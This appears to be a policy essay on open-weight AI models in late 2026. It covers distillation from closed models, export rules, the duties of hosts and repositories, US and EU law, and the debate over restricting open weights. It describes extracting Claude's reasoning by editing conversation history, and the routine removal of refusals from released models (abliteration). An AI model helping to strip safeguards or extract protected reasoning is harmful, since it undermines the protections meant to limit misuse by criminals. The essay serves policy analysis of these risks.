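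K3's uneven scores may be a sign that it was distilled from Claude Fable 5. By Moonshot AI's own figures, K3 scored close to Fable 5 on two programming tests (67.5 to 70.0 and 88.3 to 88.0). On ExploitBench, which tests hacking, K3 scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76%. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain this weakness. Fable 5's classifiers block most hacking requests, so a model trained on its outputs would have few good examples of hacking to learn from. But the scores would look much the same if Moonshot had put less work into hacking.

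Distillation doesn't seem to remove the need for computing power. Transformer reports that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors he needed 200,000 of Huawei's chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000. He may have been making excuses, but he would have less reason to complain about chips if DeepSeek could reach the frontier by distilling other companies' models.

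Stopping distillation would lengthen the open models' lag if it accounts for a lot of their progress, but would mostly inconvenience customers if it accounts for little. Anthropic has tried some measures anyway. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes changes from October that stop users from editing a conversation's history, which had made it easier to extract Claude's reasoning. Blocking suspicious accounts has limits. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, notes that companies can buy conversations from third parties, which is hard to stop because the original users may have been ordinary customers.

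### What developers, repositories and hosts can do

An open-weight developer has most of its influence before it releases the weights. It can filter the training data, test how dangerous the model can be made, or decide to keep the model closed. It can also offer the model as a service first, as Moonshot did with K3, so that outsiders can test it before the developer commits to a release. After release, the developer can enforce its licence against companies with something to lose, and withhold the next model.

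Repositories such as Hugging Face can remove a model stripped of its safety training, label it or require an account to download it, which makes casual use less likely. People can still share the files elsewhere, as they did with LLaMA, and file size is only a modest obstacle. On a 100-megabit home connection, K3 would take about a day and a half to download.

Hosting companies have more influence over the largest models, because few customers could run them at home. A company that sells answers from a stripped model can supervise its customers, as the seller of stripped GLM-5.3 could. A company that only rents out servers usually can't see which model a customer is running, but it knows who is paying. Tech Against Terrorism says companies that run models for others should investigate customers who use stripped models at scale.

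### What governments can do

A government can act quickly against a closed model because it can give orders to the company that runs it. The American order that led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 was a letter telling the company that it needed an export licence. Harvard Law Review noted that it was unsettled whether a model exports anything when it answers a person abroad, but the order took effect before any court had ruled on the question. No single company's compliance would be enough to control a published model, so Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls have to apply at the right chokepoints.

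On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted American chips in other countries. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) reports that overseas data centres serving companies from China, Russia and some other countries must now identify their end users.

According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, exporters need a licence under the rule if a data centre will give such companies more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 processors. An H100 usually has 80 GB of memory, so K3 could run on 24 of them, about 3% of the threshold. The rule may slow the training of the next Chinese open model, but it does very little to stop anyone from running a copy of the latest one with its safety training removed.

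### American and European law in late 2026

American rules on publishing weights are mostly voluntary or still proposals. In August, the White House set up a voluntary review of new frontier models, but *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that it exempted open-weight models made by American companies. Tech Policy Press published an argument for including them, because a model poses foreseeable risks whether or not its developer publishes the weights. That seems right, and the case for reviewing an open model before release is if anything stronger, since the developer can't withdraw it later.

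The Frontier Act, introduced in Congress in July, would go further. According to Transformer, it would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. For an open model, such an order would be useful only before release.

The administration's plans are unfinished. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, created on 4 October, has 120 days to recommend how to oversee AI. The task force is considering mandatory incident reports, which would work for models that developers run themselves but would miss a criminal using a private copy. Its head, Jay Clayton, has acknowledged that people can use open models for good or "nefarious" purposes, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. Zhou found that,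 as of mid-October, the government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on its trade blacklist over distillation or issued a comprehensive policy on the practice.

The European Union's AI Act is binding law and has covered general-purpose models since August 2025. Under the Act, a model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, even if they publish the weights. Open-source developers of models below that threshold are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties.

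Some capable open models fall below the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train and that gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.2 took slightly fewer. Its rough estimate for GPT-5, a closed model, is 6.6 × 10²⁵. The European Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds. The rules are harder to apply to people who remove a model's refusals. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute, and removing refusals uses a tiny fraction of that.

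### The dispute over restricting open weights

Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues that open-weight models are harder to keep safe because the developer can't revoke access or update the safeguards after release. This is true, but it doesn't settle whether governments should restrict them. Anthropic itself opposes a general ban, as SiliconANGLE reported in July in *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). OpenAI told Axios that it favours open models within a "coherent national framework", but hasn't explained how that would work.

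David Sacks, who advises the Trump administration, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government "to eliminate their open source competition". They would certainly gain from such rules, which is a good reason to check their claims. But the claim that nobody can recall published weights doesn't depend on Anthropic's word.

Supporters of open models make several arguments. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a big problem for research, since researchers can study and change open models much more freely than closed ones. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that the damage restrictions would do to innovation and liberty is a greater risk than the models themselves. Just Security published an argument that shutting down American open models would not slow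 China and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese ones.

That last argument is strong against a ban that applies only to American companies, but weaker against testing, because a developer can test a model and still publish it. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the US to make safer open models a national priority. The Manhattan Institute proposes giving American developers legal permission to cooperate against distillation and other threats in return for regularly releasing capable open models that have passed independent risk evaluations. Both proposals need either safeguards that survive release or models whose abilities pose a tolerable risk without safeguards.

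The two sides also disagree about who benefits from open models in a cyberattack. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose company used GLM-5.2 to investigate its own breach, says the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic named Papadatos answers that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both can be right about different defenders, because Hugging Face had engineers who could use an open model during an attack and most hospitals don't have such engineers.

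Tech Against Terrorism supports open models but wants developers to try to remove each model's refusals before releasing it, and to publish the result. If the refusals are easy to remove and the model is very capable, it says a controlled release or no release may be appropriate. In July it said it knew of no major open release with a published test of this kind. It had overlooked gpt-oss. OpenAI ran such a test on that model in 2025, removing its refusals almost completely, and then published both the findings and the model.

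The gpt-oss case also suggests that such a test should measure what a model can do once its refusals are removed and it has good tools and further training. People have removed refusals from nearly every open model on which they have seriously tried, so a developer can usually predict that result and learns less from testing it. Measuring capability takes much more work than an afternoon of abliteration, so a developer under commercial pressure has a reason to test only whether the refusals can be removed.
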